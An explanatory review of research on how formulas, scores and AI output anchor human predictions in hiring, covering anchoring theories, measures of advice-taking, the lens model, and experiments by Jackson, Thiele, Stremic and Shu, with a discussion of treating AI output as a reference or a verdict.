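# How Decision Aids Pull Human Predictions in Hiring, and Whether AI Output Should Be a Reference or a Verdict

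## Decision aids, predictions and anchors in hiring

Employers who choose among applicants are predicting how well each person will do the job, based on what they know now. Many use a decision aid, which is a formula, score or AI output that gives the person deciding a prediction or recommendation. People who see this output tend to make predictions closer to it than they would have made without it. This effect can help or harm, depending on how good the aid is and what the person already knew. Every employer with such a tool also has to choose whether to treat its output as the decision or as one piece of information among several, and the effect bears on that choice.

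### One applicant, three scores

Thiele, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Does Feedback Increase Decision Aid Use Among Hiring Professionals?*, used a task typical of the research. They showed 900 people with hiring experience 20 pairs of applicants, with each applicant's scores for cognitive ability, conscientiousness and an unstructured interview. Participants predicted how well each applicant would perform, from 0% (worse than all other employees) to 100% (better than all other employees), and chose which applicant in each pair to hire. They were also given a formula, which they could use or ignore. The researchers had already multiplied each score by its weight, so participants only had to add three numbers to get the formula's prediction.

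Suppose a manager is assessing an applicant with the scores below, each from 0 to 100. The scores and weights are made up, but the weights follow Thiele and colleagues, who told their participants that cognitive ability predicts performance well, conscientiousness moderately, and an unstructured interview weakly.

| Predictor | Score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
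| Conscientiousness | 70 | 0.3 | 21 |
| Unstructured interview | 45 | 0.2 | 9 |
| Formula's prediction | | | 70 |

A manager who sat through that interview and came away unimpressed might say 50.

Each of the three scores is a predictor, which is information about the applicant that someone uses to predict later performance. The criterion is the outcome they are predicting, such as a supervisor's rating after a year. Validity is the correlation between predictions and the criterion across many applicants, which several of the experiments call accuracy. A single case can't establish validity. If this applicant later earns a rating of 55, the manager's prediction will have been closer than the formula's, but we would still have little evidence about which of them to trust for future applicants.

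The formula is an example of mechanical prediction, which combines the predictors by the same fixed rule for every applicant. The manager's 50 is a holistic prediction, which older texts call clinical prediction, because she combined the scores in her head. Shu (2018) points out in *Debias Human Judgment with a Common Decision Bias* that the distinction concerns how people combine information, not how they collect it. An interview rating is one person's impression, but a formula that multiplies it by 0.2 still handles it mechanically. The simplest mechanical rule is unit weighting, which gives every predictor the same weight. Here it yields (80 + 70 + 45) / 3 = 65, five points below the weighted formula, because the poor interview now counts for a third of the total instead of a fifth.

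Fixed rules generally predict at least as well as people do, yet most hiring decisions still depend on someone's judgement. In 1966 Sawyer described a compromise he called clinical synthesis, in which a person receives the statistical prediction along with the rest of the data and makes the final decision. Shu sets a modest standard for this arrangement, which is that the person should do better with the prediction than without it, even if they don't beat the formula.

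### Why a number pulls an estimate towards it

The best-known evidence on this point comes from outside hiring. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each quantity, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The medians differed by 20 points, more than a third of the 55-point difference between the arbitrary starting numbers.

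Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they saw beforehand, called an anchor, even when it carries no information. People can also produce the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave higher estimates than students who saw the same numbers in ascending order, as one would expect if they multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated. A manager's first impression of an applicant could plausibly anchor her later estimate in the same way.

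Glancing at a number may not be enough to anchor an estimate. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues that Shu reviews, people who only counted the digits of an arbitrary number showed no anchoring, but people who compared it with a related number did. Nobody had asked them to compare the arbitrary number with the quantity they were estimating. It is unclear how much attention anchoring requires.

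Psychologists have offered three main explanations for anchoring, which have different implications when the anchor is a real forecast rather than the result of a wheel spin.

The oldest explanation of anchoring is insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move towards values they find plausible, and stop too soon. If so, a forecast from a credible source should influence estimates more, because people see less reason to move away from it. But this explanation is incomplete for hiring, because people adjust when an anchor seems implausible, and a predicted performance of 70 is an ordinary number. Anchors that people see only subliminally also shift estimates, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate adjustment.

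Selective availability explains anchoring through memory. Someone who considers whether 70 might be right looks for reasons why it would be, and those reasons then come to mind most easily when they make the final estimate. In the applicant's case, they would be the strong ability score and the decent conscientiousness score. Shu describes a test of this by Bahník and Strack, who asked people whether the average annual temperature in New York City was above or below 102 °F. That question raised estimates of the average winter temperature to 35.1 °F, against 29.5 °F in a control group, but left summer estimates about the same (81.5 against 82.7). A high anchor makes people think of summer, but a question about summer does that anyway, so the anchor raised only the winter estimates. On this account, the source of a forecast need not matter, provided that people compare the forecast with the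 case in front of them. Contrary to this account, Mochon and Frederick found that people anchored about equally on a price when judging a camera, whether the earlier comparison had concerned a camera or a GPS device.

The remaining explanation is that people take the anchor as a clue to the right answer, sometimes after careful thought and sometimes because they lack the motivation or ability to think about it. Here too a credible source should strengthen the effect, and some findings from outside hiring are consistent with this. People estimating the population of Chicago gave more weight to a number from a highly credible source, and participants who proposed criminal sentences moved further towards an expert's judgement than towards a layperson's judgement of an unrelated case. Earlier studies of the anchor's relevance gave mixed results, perhaps because their samples were small. All three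 processes could operate at once, and Shu concludes that no single theory covers every case.

A formula's prediction is an anchor whenever the manager sees it before she makes her own estimate. Unlike the wheel's number, it contains information about the applicant. *Judgment under Uncertainty* states in its abstract that people usually adjust from an anchor "when a relevant value is available" and that such shortcuts are usually effective. A manager who moves from 50 towards 70 may be anchoring as people did with the wheel, or she may have realised that she gave one bad interview too much weight. Her final number looks the same either way, and researchers disagree about whether to call the shift "bias". "Pull" is the neutral term for how much closer predictions are to the aid's output when people see it than when they do not, whatever the cause.

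### Measuring the pull

The simplest measure of how closely a person's predictions match the aid's is average deviation, the mean absolute difference between the two. A smaller value means closer agreement. If the aid predicts 70, 55 and 40 for three applicants and the manager predicts 62, 58 and 44, the differences are 8, 3 and 4, so her average deviation is 5 points.

The correlation between a person's predictions and the aid's measures whether the two rise and fall together from one applicant to the next. A manager who always predicts exactly 15 points below the aid has a perfect correlation with it and an average deviation of 15. Shu computed both for every participant. This is sensible because an employer who hires from the top of a ranking cares mostly about the correlation, while one who uses a cut-off score also cares about the deviation.

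Weight on advice follows a single estimate as it changes. The person makes a first estimate, sees the advice and gives a final estimate:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If the manager starts at 50, sees the aid's 70 and settles on 62, she has moved 12 of a possible 20 points, so the weight is 12 / 20 = 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the aid, and 1 means she adopted its number. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, cites two weights from outside hiring, an average of about 0.3 from general research on advice and 0.54 from a study of general practitioners who saw an AI's estimates of cancer risk.

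The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can exaggerate small changes when the two are close. If the manager starts at 69, sees advice of 70 and ends at 72, her weight is 3. If she sees the same advice but moves away from it, from 50 to 38, her weight is −0.6. Many researchers clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that clipping can shift the average towards the middle and hide how far people moved. They also discuss an alternative that divides the size of the person's move by the sum of that move and the remaining distance to the advice. This measure always stays between 0 and 1 but ignores direction, so the manager who dropped to 38 would score 12 / (12 + 32), or about 0.27, as if she had moved part of the way towards the advice.

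The method of averaging can also change the reported weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, reports both an average of each participant's weights and a pooled least-squares estimate, which gives more influence to rounds where the first estimate and the advice were far apart. Suppose the manager moves her estimate 12 points toward the advice for an applicant where the gap is 20, and not at all for another where the gap is 2. Her weights are 0.6 and 0, with a mean of 0.3, but the pooled estimate is 0.59. Readers who compare weights from two studies should check how each figure was calculated.

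Weight on advice also requires a first estimate, which many hiring experiments don't collect because the aid is on the screen from the start. Suppose a participant sees the aid's 70 and answers 62. She might have said 50 on her own and moved 12 points, or she might have said 62 anyway. A manager's prediction and a formula's are based on the same scores, so they will agree to some extent even if the manager never sees the formula's output. To separate pull from agreement, researchers assign people at random to see the aid or not, measure the distance to the aid's output in both groups, and take the difference as the pull. Shu did this by measuring how far people who saw no anchors were from what the anchors would have been. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, took their comparison estimates from a separate calibration group that saw no anchor, and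 set the anchors for everyone else at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. A group comparison gives only the average pull and cannot identify which individuals moved.

Thiele and colleagues gave the formula to all their participants and measured how closely predictions and choices matched it. This design can show whether one group relied on the formula more than another, but because nobody worked without the formula, it can't show how much the formula changed anyone's predictions or choices.

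Asking people for a first estimate may itself change what they do next. Someone who has just committed to 50 may be less willing to revise it. Himmelstein and Budescu study this question directly in *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*. Rosbach and colleagues put two weeks between the unaided and aided estimates, which should weaken any such commitment. But people's answers can also drift over two weeks, so a pathologist who would have answered differently the second time anyway will seem to have responded to the AI.

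### When a closer prediction is a better one

All of these measures concern agreement with the aid, and none of them shows whether the pull made predictions more accurate. For that, researchers need the criterion, and many of them analyse it with the lens model, a framework that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It describes the person and the world in the same terms. A regression of the manager's predictions on the applicants' scores gives the weights that she in effect used. A regression of actual performance on the same scores gives the weights that would have predicted it best. Her accuracy then depends on how predictable performance is from these scores at all, how well her weights match the best ones, and how consistently she applies them. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write the relation, which Tucker formulated in 1964, as

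$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

- $r_a$ is accuracy, the correlation between the person's predictions and the criterion.
- $R_e$ is predictability, the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted sum of the predictors.
- $G$ is matching, the correlation between what the person's weights predict and what the best weights predict.
- $R_s$ is consistency, the correlation between the person's actual predictions and those that her own weights imply.
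- $C$ is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the person picks up something real that the weighted sums miss, such as a fact about the applicant that no score records.

When $C$ is zero, accuracy is simply the product of the other three terms, and no amount of skill can lift it above $R_e$.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers in many fields besides hiring (the published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249). Accuracy averaged 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80, predictability 0.79 and $C$ only 0.05. Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three predictors and 0.71 in tasks with more, and an applicant's file usually holds more than three. Neither matching nor consistency was noticeably higher where the outcome was more predictable. Low accuracy in a hiring study may therefore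 occur because the scores predict job performance poorly, not because the people reading them judge poorly.

The equation also shows how an aid can help and hurt at once. If $R_e$ is 0.50 for a job, and a manager has matching of 0.90, consistency of 0.80 and $C$ of zero, her accuracy is 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.36. If an aid that uses unit weighting raises her consistency to 0.95, her accuracy rises to 0.43. But the aid may also draw her towards equal weights when the best weights are unequal. If that lowers her matching to 0.80, her accuracy is 0.38, and most of the gain is lost. If her matching falls below about 0.76, she is less accurate than she was without the aid.

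### Reference and verdict

AI output is a reference when the employer offers it as one piece of information and leaves the prediction to the person assessing the candidate. It is a verdict when it stands as the decision unless someone formally overrides it. Everyday use of the two words doesn't separate how the employer words the output, when the assessor sees it, and who may depart from it.

The wording of an AI output can give the wrong impression of how much it influences or binds a manager. Suppose a company labels an applicant's score of 70 "for reference only", but shows it before the manager has opened the file and requires anyone who departs from it by more than ten points to justify this in writing to a superior. Showing the score first lets it act as an anchor, and the rule on departures brings it much closer to a verdict. Another company's software might print "Recommendation: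 reject" in red, but only after the manager has recorded her own prediction. If she can ignore the recommendation without explanation, it has only the authority of a reference, even though it is worded as a verdict.

An experiment that varies only the label on an output provides evidence about wording, so an employer can't use it to predict what would happen if managers lost the right to disagree. If a company asks managers to record a prediction before they see the aid, as researchers do to measure weight on advice, it can track how far each manager's prediction shifts afterward, but asking may itself change the size of that shift.

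Measures of pull work best when the aid's output is a reference, because the person can then choose any number. When the output is a verdict, it becomes the decision unless someone overrides it, so the more useful measures are how often people override it and whether those overrides turn out to be right. Anyone who can override the verdict has still seen the number, which may pull her judgement of whether an applicant deserves an exception.

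## Experiments that gave people a hiring formula

*Examining Factors Influencing Use of a Decision Aid in Personnel Selection* (Jackson, Young and colleagues, 2019) reports two online experiments that compared people who had a hiring formula with people who didn't. The first had 154 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the second had 519 hiring professionals, according to *Implementing evidence-based assessment and selection in organizations* (Neumann, Niessen and Meijer, 2021). The experiments also examined the effects of feedback and of the predictors' validity.

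People who had the aid made predictions significantly closer to the aid's than people who didn't. Jackson (2016), in a dissertation of the same title, adds that their predictions still differed from the aid's, so the aid pulled them only part of the way. "Significantly" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, which could still be small.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that people who are given an aid "will use it to some degree". "Use" suggests intent, but predictions closer to the formula's don't establish it. A formula gives a manager a number she can copy or drift towards, and it also shows her which predictors matter most. If she reads that cognitive ability counts for half, she may give it more weight from then on and end up closer to the formula without working out its prediction. They also found that people weighted the predictors differently, so an average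 pull towards the formula can hide much variation between managers.

When the predictors were highly valid, people with the aid relied on it more as they made more decisions. They may have noticed that it was predicting well, or the calculation may have become easier with practice. Either way, an experiment with only a few decisions could underestimate how much managers would rely on a good formula they use every week.

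### A formula that was right by construction

Thiele and colleagues' 2020 experiment used a modified version of the same task, and the paper's appendix shows one pair of applicants in full. Each score is a percentile rank, so Candidate A's 73 for cognitive ability means A did better than 73% of other people on that test.

| Predictor | Weight | A: score | A: weighted | B: score | B: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
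| Cognitive ability | 0.50 | 73 | 36.5 | 86 | 43.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.40 | 55 | 22.0 | 59 | 23.6 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.10 | 19 | 1.9 | 98 | 9.8 |
| Formula's prediction | | | 60.4 | | 76.4 |

B scores 16 points higher on the formula. Almost half of that lead comes from the interview, even though its weight is only 0.10, because the candidates' interview scores are 79 points apart and their cognitive ability scores only 13.

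In this example, participants saw 36.5 + 22 + 1.9 on the screen but not the total of 60.4, so anyone who didn't add the numbers had no overall prediction to anchor on. Hiring software that shows a finished score next to an applicant's name might therefore pull people's predictions more strongly than this formula did.

The researchers also had to decide how well each applicant would eventually perform, since nobody was really hired. They followed the approach of Jackson and colleagues, which starts from the formula's own prediction and adds random error. Their footnote is compact, but the natural reading is

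$$\text{performance} = 100 \times \operatorname{logistic}\big(\operatorname{logit}(p) + e\big)$$

- $p$ is the formula's prediction as a proportion, so 0.764 for Candidate B.
- $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which stretches the scale so that the error can't push performance below 0 or above 100.
- $e$ is a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
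- $\operatorname{logistic}$ reverses the logit and turns the result back into a proportion.

About two-thirds of outcomes for Candidate B would fall between 54 and 90. If the two candidates' prediction errors are independent, A would outperform B about 30% of the time, despite a predicted score 16 points lower.

So the formula was often wrong about individuals, but nobody could have improved on it, because it used exactly the weights that generated the outcomes and everything else was random. In lens model terms, its matching was perfect, and $C$ was zero because the scores left out nothing that an observant manager could have picked up. Any move towards the formula's number made a prediction more accurate on average.

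Employers are never in this position, because they have to estimate weights from past employees or choose them by judgement, and a manager may know something relevant that no test recorded. The experiment shows only how hiring professionals respond to a trustworthy formula in a task where a bad choice has no consequences for them. It can't show whether following a real company's formula would improve that company's hiring.

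### Telling people how far off they were

Managers rarely get clear information about how accurate their hiring predictions are, and they don't see how the applicants they rejected would have done. Thiele and colleagues thought people would rely more on the formula if they had this information. Their 900 participants came from Mechanical Turk and from panels run by the survey company Qualtrics. All had jobs and at least two years of hiring experience, with a median of five years, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed any of five attention checks.

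In a two-by-two design, the researchers randomised whether participants learned after each decision how many percentage points their own prediction had missed by and, separately, whether they learned how far the formula had missed. They expected each kind of feedback to increase use of the formula and the combination to work best, because a manager who learns only that she was off by 20 points still doesn't know whether the formula would have done better.

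Neither feedback on people's own accuracy nor feedback on the formula's accuracy significantly changed how much they agreed with the formula. The p-values were 0.49 and 0.71, respectively, for agreement with its choices, and 0.42 and 0.55 for agreement with its predictions. Combining the two kinds of feedback had no special effect either. With 900 people making 20 decisions each, a large effect would probably have been detected.

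Participants who received no feedback on their own predictions drifted slightly away from the formula's numbers over the 20 decisions, while those who received it stayed about as close as they had been at the start. Perhaps the feedback kept people attentive in a task that involved adding up three numbers forty times. Thiele and colleagues scored agreement as 100 minus the gap in points and then took its logarithm. On average, the logarithm fell by about 0.001 per decision. If they used natural logarithms, a participant who began with a score of 85 would have ended at about 83. They say that effects this close to zero may have no practical importance.

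Trust in the formula made no visible difference either. Before the task, participants rated statements such as "The prediction formula is dependable" on a seven-point scale. Their trust correlated at 0.001 with matching the formula's choices and at −0.028 with matching its numbers. An employer who asks managers whether they trust a hiring tool may learn very little about whether they follow it.

Random error is probably part of the reason the feedback did so little. In the appendix's sample feedback, a participant predicts 50 for both applicants, as someone might without looking at the scores. The formula predicts 49.1 and 25.1, and the applicants' actual performance is 56 and 3. The participant is off by 6 and 47 points, and the formula by 6.9 and 22.1. The formula is far more accurate overall, but the participant's guess is slightly closer for the first applicant. People who see a run of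 results like this may reasonably find it hard to tell how much better the formula is.

People may also judge the two sets of errors by different standards. Thiele and colleagues cite earlier work by Dongen and Maanen in which people blamed their own mistakes on circumstances they couldn't control and an aid's mistakes on lasting flaws in the aid. Someone who reasons like this could see both error figures and still prefer her own judgement. But participants who saw the formula's errors used it no less than those who didn't. This doesn't fit the best-known finding of this kind, from Dietvorst and colleagues, that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Thiele and colleagues suggest that experienced hiring professionals may behave differently from the students and general online samples in earlier research, although hiring experience was almost unrelated to use of the formula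 in their own sample.

In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Applications of Judgment and Decision Making*, an editorial for the journal issue that carried the experiment, Kausel and Jackson (2020) describe it as the first empirical test of whether feedback gets people to use decision aids. That seems too generous, since Jackson's earlier experiments had already included feedback. Neumann and colleagues group seven studies under outcome feedback and advance instruction, and conclude that outcome feedback is associated with less use of evidence-based decision procedures. This could happen if a manager changes her weights after every wrong prediction. She would be reacting to random error, so her predictions would become less consistent and move away from any fixed formula.

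Feedback might still help people decide when to use an aid. Outside hiring, *Adapting to the algorithm* (2022) reports experiments in which people received feedback on their own ability and information about an algorithm's accuracy. Most consulted the algorithm on the harder cases and ignored or overruled it on the easier ones. Thiele and colleagues analysed the average level of agreement, which could miss such a change. Their task also gave people less reason to be selective, because the random error had the same spread for every applicant.

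### The same choice with a different number

Thiele and colleagues measured use of the formula by how well participants matched its choice and how well they matched its numbers. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.138). Random choice doesn't explain this, because participants usually hired the applicant they had rated higher. The correlation between the difference in their predictions and their choice was 0.663.

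The measures can give opposite results for the same person. The formula predicts 60.4 for Candidate A and 76.4 for Candidate B. Suppose one manager predicts 45 and 62. She chooses B, the candidate the formula ranks higher, but her predictions differ from the formula's by an average of 14.9 points. Another manager predicts 69 and 68. He chooses A, although his predictions differ from the formula's by an average of only 8.5 points. Researchers who measure average deviation would count him as the heavier user of the formula, while those who look at his choice would say he rejected it.

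This happens because a choice between two applicants depends only on which one is rated higher. A manager who rates everyone harshly can differ widely from the formula on every score and still make the same hires. Thiele and colleagues give a similar explanation for their result. But when two applicants are nearly tied, a difference of a point or two is enough to reverse the choice.

Matching choices can also overstate how much people use a formula. Candidate B scores higher on all three predictors, so anyone who thinks higher scores are better will choose B, with or without a formula. Even someone tossing a coin will agree with the formula half the time. The informative pairs are those where the predictors conflict, such as when one applicant has a much better test score and the other a much better interview.

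A group without the formula would show how much people's predictions agree with it anyway. Jackson and colleagues included such a group, but Thiele and colleagues did not. Thiele and colleagues also told all their participants how strong each predictor was. They acknowledge that this may have led people to weight the scores much as the formula did, which would leave less room for differences between the groups.

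They also argue that participants can't have made full use of this information, because the two kinds of matching would then have been more strongly correlated. This argument is weak, because if every participant had followed the formula exactly, everyone would have scored perfectly on both measures, and with no variation there would be no correlation to calculate. A low correlation shows that the measures pick up different things, but it is little evidence of how much people relied on the formula.

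### Letting managers change the weights

Giving people practice with a formula or some control over it might increase their use of it, even if telling them about errors doesn't. Stremic, Thiele and Jackson tested both in *Examining the Effects of Experience and Customization on Decision Aid Use*, a 2018 conference poster. The poster has much less detail than a journal article, so its results are best treated as preliminary.

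The 372 participants, hiring professionals from Qualtrics panels, worked through 20 pairs of applicants in a modified version of Jackson's task. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to gain experience with the formula beforehand, and randomly allowed some to adjust its weights. They predicted that both would lead people to use the formula more, partly because research by Dietvorst and colleagues had suggested that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can modify it.

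As predicted, experience with the formula brought people's choices and predictions closer to the formula's. Letting people adjust the weights moved both further away. Agreement was highest among people who had experience with the formula and could not change it.

The poster's statistics appear to contain errors. A regression coefficient and its test statistic should have the same sign, but the poster lists a coefficient of 0.20 with a z of −6.48 for the effect of experience on choices, and a coefficient of 0.43 with a t of −19.91 for the effect of adjustable weights on predictions. The minus signs are probably misprints, because the coefficients fit the written conclusions.

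A larger problem is that agreement is hard to define once a manager has changed the formula. Suppose she thinks the interview deserves more weight and resets the weights to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Her version predicts 51.4 for Candidate A and 81.5 for Candidate B. If she enters exactly those numbers, she is relying on her formula completely, but her predictions are 9 points away from the original formula's for A and about 5 for B. The poster doesn't specify which version the researchers compared people with. If it was the original, some of the gap between the groups would result simply from letting people change the weights, and that part wouldn't be evidence of whether they had gone back to intuition.

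Stremic and colleagues also conclude that customisation "results in poorer selection decisions". They report lower agreement with the formula, but do not report accuracy against the applicants' later performance. If they generated performance from the original weights, as Thiele and colleagues did, moving away from those weights would make predictions worse on average. In a company whose weights are doubtful, a manager's changes might improve the formula or damage it, and her employer couldn't tell which from agreement with the original.

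The effects of repetition also differed between the experiments. In Jackson and colleagues' studies, reliance on the aid grew over time when the predictors were highly valid. In the poster's experiment, agreement with the formula's choices fell over the 20 decisions, while agreement with its numbers showed no significant trend. Thiele and colleagues found no trend in agreement with the choices and a very small decline in agreement with the numbers. These differences are all within a single session. None of the experiments followed managers through months of real hiring, long enough for them to form habits and see some of their hires at work.

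## An experiment that used anchoring to improve hiring predictions

Anchoring is difficult to prevent. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, reports an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, and the effect stays large after a correction for publication bias. In a 2018 University of Minnesota dissertation, Shu tried to use anchoring to improve predictions. The idea was that an employer could show people a reasonably good prediction first, and their tendency to stay close to it would improve their own predictions.

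Jackson and colleagues had simulated their applicants' performance. Shu used data on real employees, so it was possible to check whether predictions that moved towards the aid also moved towards the employees' actual performance.

### Forty employees and a suggested score

Shu recruited 1,400 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed valid responses from 1,234 of them. Few had done much hiring. They rated how often they had done hiring tasks such as interviewing applicants or checking references, and the average rating was 1.92 on a five-point scale where 2 means "a few times".

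Each participant made predictions about 40 employees from their scores on five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, openness, emotional stability and conscientiousness. The data came from *Citizenship and counterproductive behavior* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2006), for which a large and diverse sample of employees completed established measures of personality and work behaviour. Participants predicted an "integrity score" from 0 to 100, where a higher score meant that the employee was less likely to engage in counterproductive work behaviour, which includes theft, absenteeism, deliberately careless work and harassment. The task was narrower than most hiring decisions, because all these people already had jobs and avoiding such behaviour is only part of doing a job well.

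A control group of 189 people made their predictions from the personality scores alone. The other 1,045 also saw an anchor, a predicted integrity score for each employee, before making their own prediction. Shu always calculated the anchor by unit weighting, but some participants read that it came from a formula, others that it came from a professional assessor, and others that it came from a statistical model of an expert's judgements. Within each of these groups, about half the participants saw the number to one decimal place and the rest saw it rounded to the nearest ten.

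The dissertation's appendix prints one trial, from the group that saw precise numbers and read that they came from a formula:

1. The participant read a reminder that people who score higher on agreeableness, emotional stability and especially conscientiousness tend to have higher integrity.
2. The screen showed the scores of an employee called Mark: 84.9 for extraversion, 53.0 for agreeableness, 99.6 for openness, 29.1 for emotional stability and 15.7 for conscientiousness.
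3. Below them was a predicted integrity score of 64.8. The text described estimates of this kind as "highly accurate" and told the participant to feel free to adjust it.
4. The participant had to say whether 64.8 was too high, too low or just appropriate for Mark.
5. The participant gave their own prediction from 0 to 100 and rated their confidence in it.

People in the control group went straight from the scores to their own prediction. The study took a median of about 42 minutes, and the most accurate quarter of participants earned a one-dollar bonus.

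The fourth step made people compare the number with Mark, as Tversky and Kahneman had done with the wheel's number. Software that only displays a score doesn't force this comparison, so it might pull predictions less. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports weak or absent effects when people see a number incidentally, although a score next to an applicant's name is far more relevant than the numbers in most of those studies.

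The anchor was probably too generous to Mark. His highest scores are for extraversion and openness, the two weakest predictors, and his lowest is for conscientiousness, the strongest. Anyone who took the reminder seriously should have answered "too high". (A plain average of his scores is 56.5, so Shu must have rescaled either the scores or their total to arrive at 64.8.)

### What seeing the anchor changed

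| Measure | Saw the anchor | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average deviation from the anchor | 10.14 | 17.49 |
| Correlation with the anchor | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Consistency | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Matching | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Weight on conscientiousness | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Weight on emotional stability | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Weight on agreeableness | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Weight on openness | 0.12 | 0.03 |
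| Weight on extraversion | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The differences in matching and in the weight on emotional stability fall just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06 for each), and agreeableness shows no difference. The other differences are significant.

Seeing the anchor moved people's predictions an average of 7.35 points closer to it and raised their correlation with it by 0.19, compared with a control group that didn't see it. The control group's predictions still had a 0.68 correlation with the anchor because they were based on the same five scores, and most people treat a higher score on any of these traits as a good sign.

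That 0.68 is close to what we would expect from the other figures in the table. If the five scores were uncorrelated and equally spread out, a sum using the control group's average weights would correlate at about 0.76 with an equally weighted sum. People with a consistency of 0.89 follow their own weights imperfectly, which lowers the correlation to 0.76 × 0.89 = 0.68. The exact match is partly luck, because individuals' weights varied a great deal.

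Accuracy rose even though people who saw the anchor gave less weight to conscientiousness, the best predictor. Its share of the total weight fell from 46% to 30%, while the combined share of extraversion and openness rose from 3% to 24%. The anchor gives all five traits equal weight, so anyone who moves part of the way towards it gives the weak predictors more weight, even without deciding that extraversion matters. For Mark's scores as displayed, the control group's average weights give about 31, the anchor group's give about 46, and equal weights give 56.5.

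Greater consistency offset some of this harm. The anchor combines the scores in the same way every time, so people who stay close to it become more consistent almost automatically. Among those who saw the anchor, consistency correlated at 0.61 with how closely their predictions followed it, but only at 0.28 with accuracy.

Matching didn't fall either, and may have risen, despite the shift away from conscientiousness. The table shows average weights, and an average can look sensible when one person gives a trait far too much weight and another gives it far too little, even though both predict badly. Many people in the control group used weights far from the average, while people who saw the anchor were much more alike. The standard deviation of the weight on conscientiousness was 0.33 in the control group and 0.14 among people who saw the anchor. For extraversion, it was 0.61 compared with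 0.10, although a few extreme cases may have inflated the larger figure.

Many participants may also have missed the advice about which traits mattered. Before the task they answered eight questions about the instructions, and nearly half failed the one that asked which traits go with less counterproductive behaviour. Shu left that question out when scoring the check. The question required people to select every correct trait, so some who failed probably got it partly right. But moving towards equal weights would do little harm to the predictions of someone who doesn't know that conscientiousness matters most.

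The reported averages fit the lens model equation poorly, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from consistency and how much from matching. Predictability averaged 0.45 in both groups, so multiplying the three terms gives 0.76 × 0.45 × 0.94 = 0.32 for people who saw the anchor and 0.71 × 0.45 × 0.89 = 0.28 for the control group. The actual accuracies were 0.41 and 0.38. These gaps look too large to be explained by averaging the terms before multiplying them, or by the equation's term for unexplained variation, which adds about 0.01.

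A simpler account needs only the correlations. People who saw the anchor were more accurate than the anchor itself by 0.03 on average, which puts the anchor's own accuracy at about 0.38, the same as the control group's. When two predictions are equally accurate but make partly different errors, their average is more accurate than either. If both have an accuracy of 0.38 and they correlate at 0.68, then after standardising them we would expect their average to have an accuracy of

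$$\frac{0.38 + 0.38}{\sqrt{2 + 2 \times 0.68}} \approx 0.41$$

People who saw the anchor did about as well as the control group would have if Shu had averaged its predictions with the anchor. An employer could do that averaging without showing managers the anchor.

The improvement is small in practical terms. Suppose an employer uses predictions to choose between two people drawn at random from a large pool. If predictions and outcomes follow a normal distribution, the employer will pick the better one about 62 times in 100 with an accuracy of 0.38, and about 63 times with an accuracy of 0.41.

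### Decimals, labels and experience

Shu expected a precise anchor to pull predictions more strongly than a rounded one, because earlier research had found that people adjust in smaller steps from precise numbers. The precise anchors pulled predictions only about 0.6 points closer on the 100-point scale, and they made no difference to the correlation. If Shu measured everyone's distance from the unrounded number, the rounding itself would explain some of that 0.6-point difference.

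The label made no measurable difference to how closely people's predictions followed the anchor. Shu had predicted that people would stay closest to the anchor when they thought it came from an expert, since many managers prefer human judgement to formulas. Average deviation differed by only about a tenth of a point between the formula label and each of the others. Shu takes this as tentative support for selective availability, the memory-based explanation, in which a number's source need not matter.

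Another possibility is that participants found every source credible. In Mark's trial, they read that the method was highly accurate. If people in the other groups read the same claim, they had little reason to treat an expert and a formula differently. The claim also overstated the accuracy of the anchor, which was no more accurate than the control group.

The label may have affected accuracy when the anchor was precise. People who thought a precise number came from an expert averaged 0.39 in accuracy, compared with 0.43 for those who thought it came from a formula. With rounded numbers, both groups averaged 0.42. Shu had predicted that the expert label would improve accuracy, and this is one of many comparisons in the dissertation, so the result needs replication before anyone uses it to choose a label.

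After the task, participants rated how important the anchor had been and how much they had based their predictions on it. These ratings did not closely match their actual use of it. Reported use correlated at −0.30 with average deviation from the anchor, so people who reported using it more made predictions that tended to be slightly closer to it. People who thought the anchor came from a formula rated it as more important than did people who thought it came from an expert, but their predictions were no closer to it. Participants with lower scores on a short reasoning test also reported using the anchor more, although their predictions were about as far from it as everyone else's. Thiele and colleagues found a similar gap between people's trust in a formula and their use of it.

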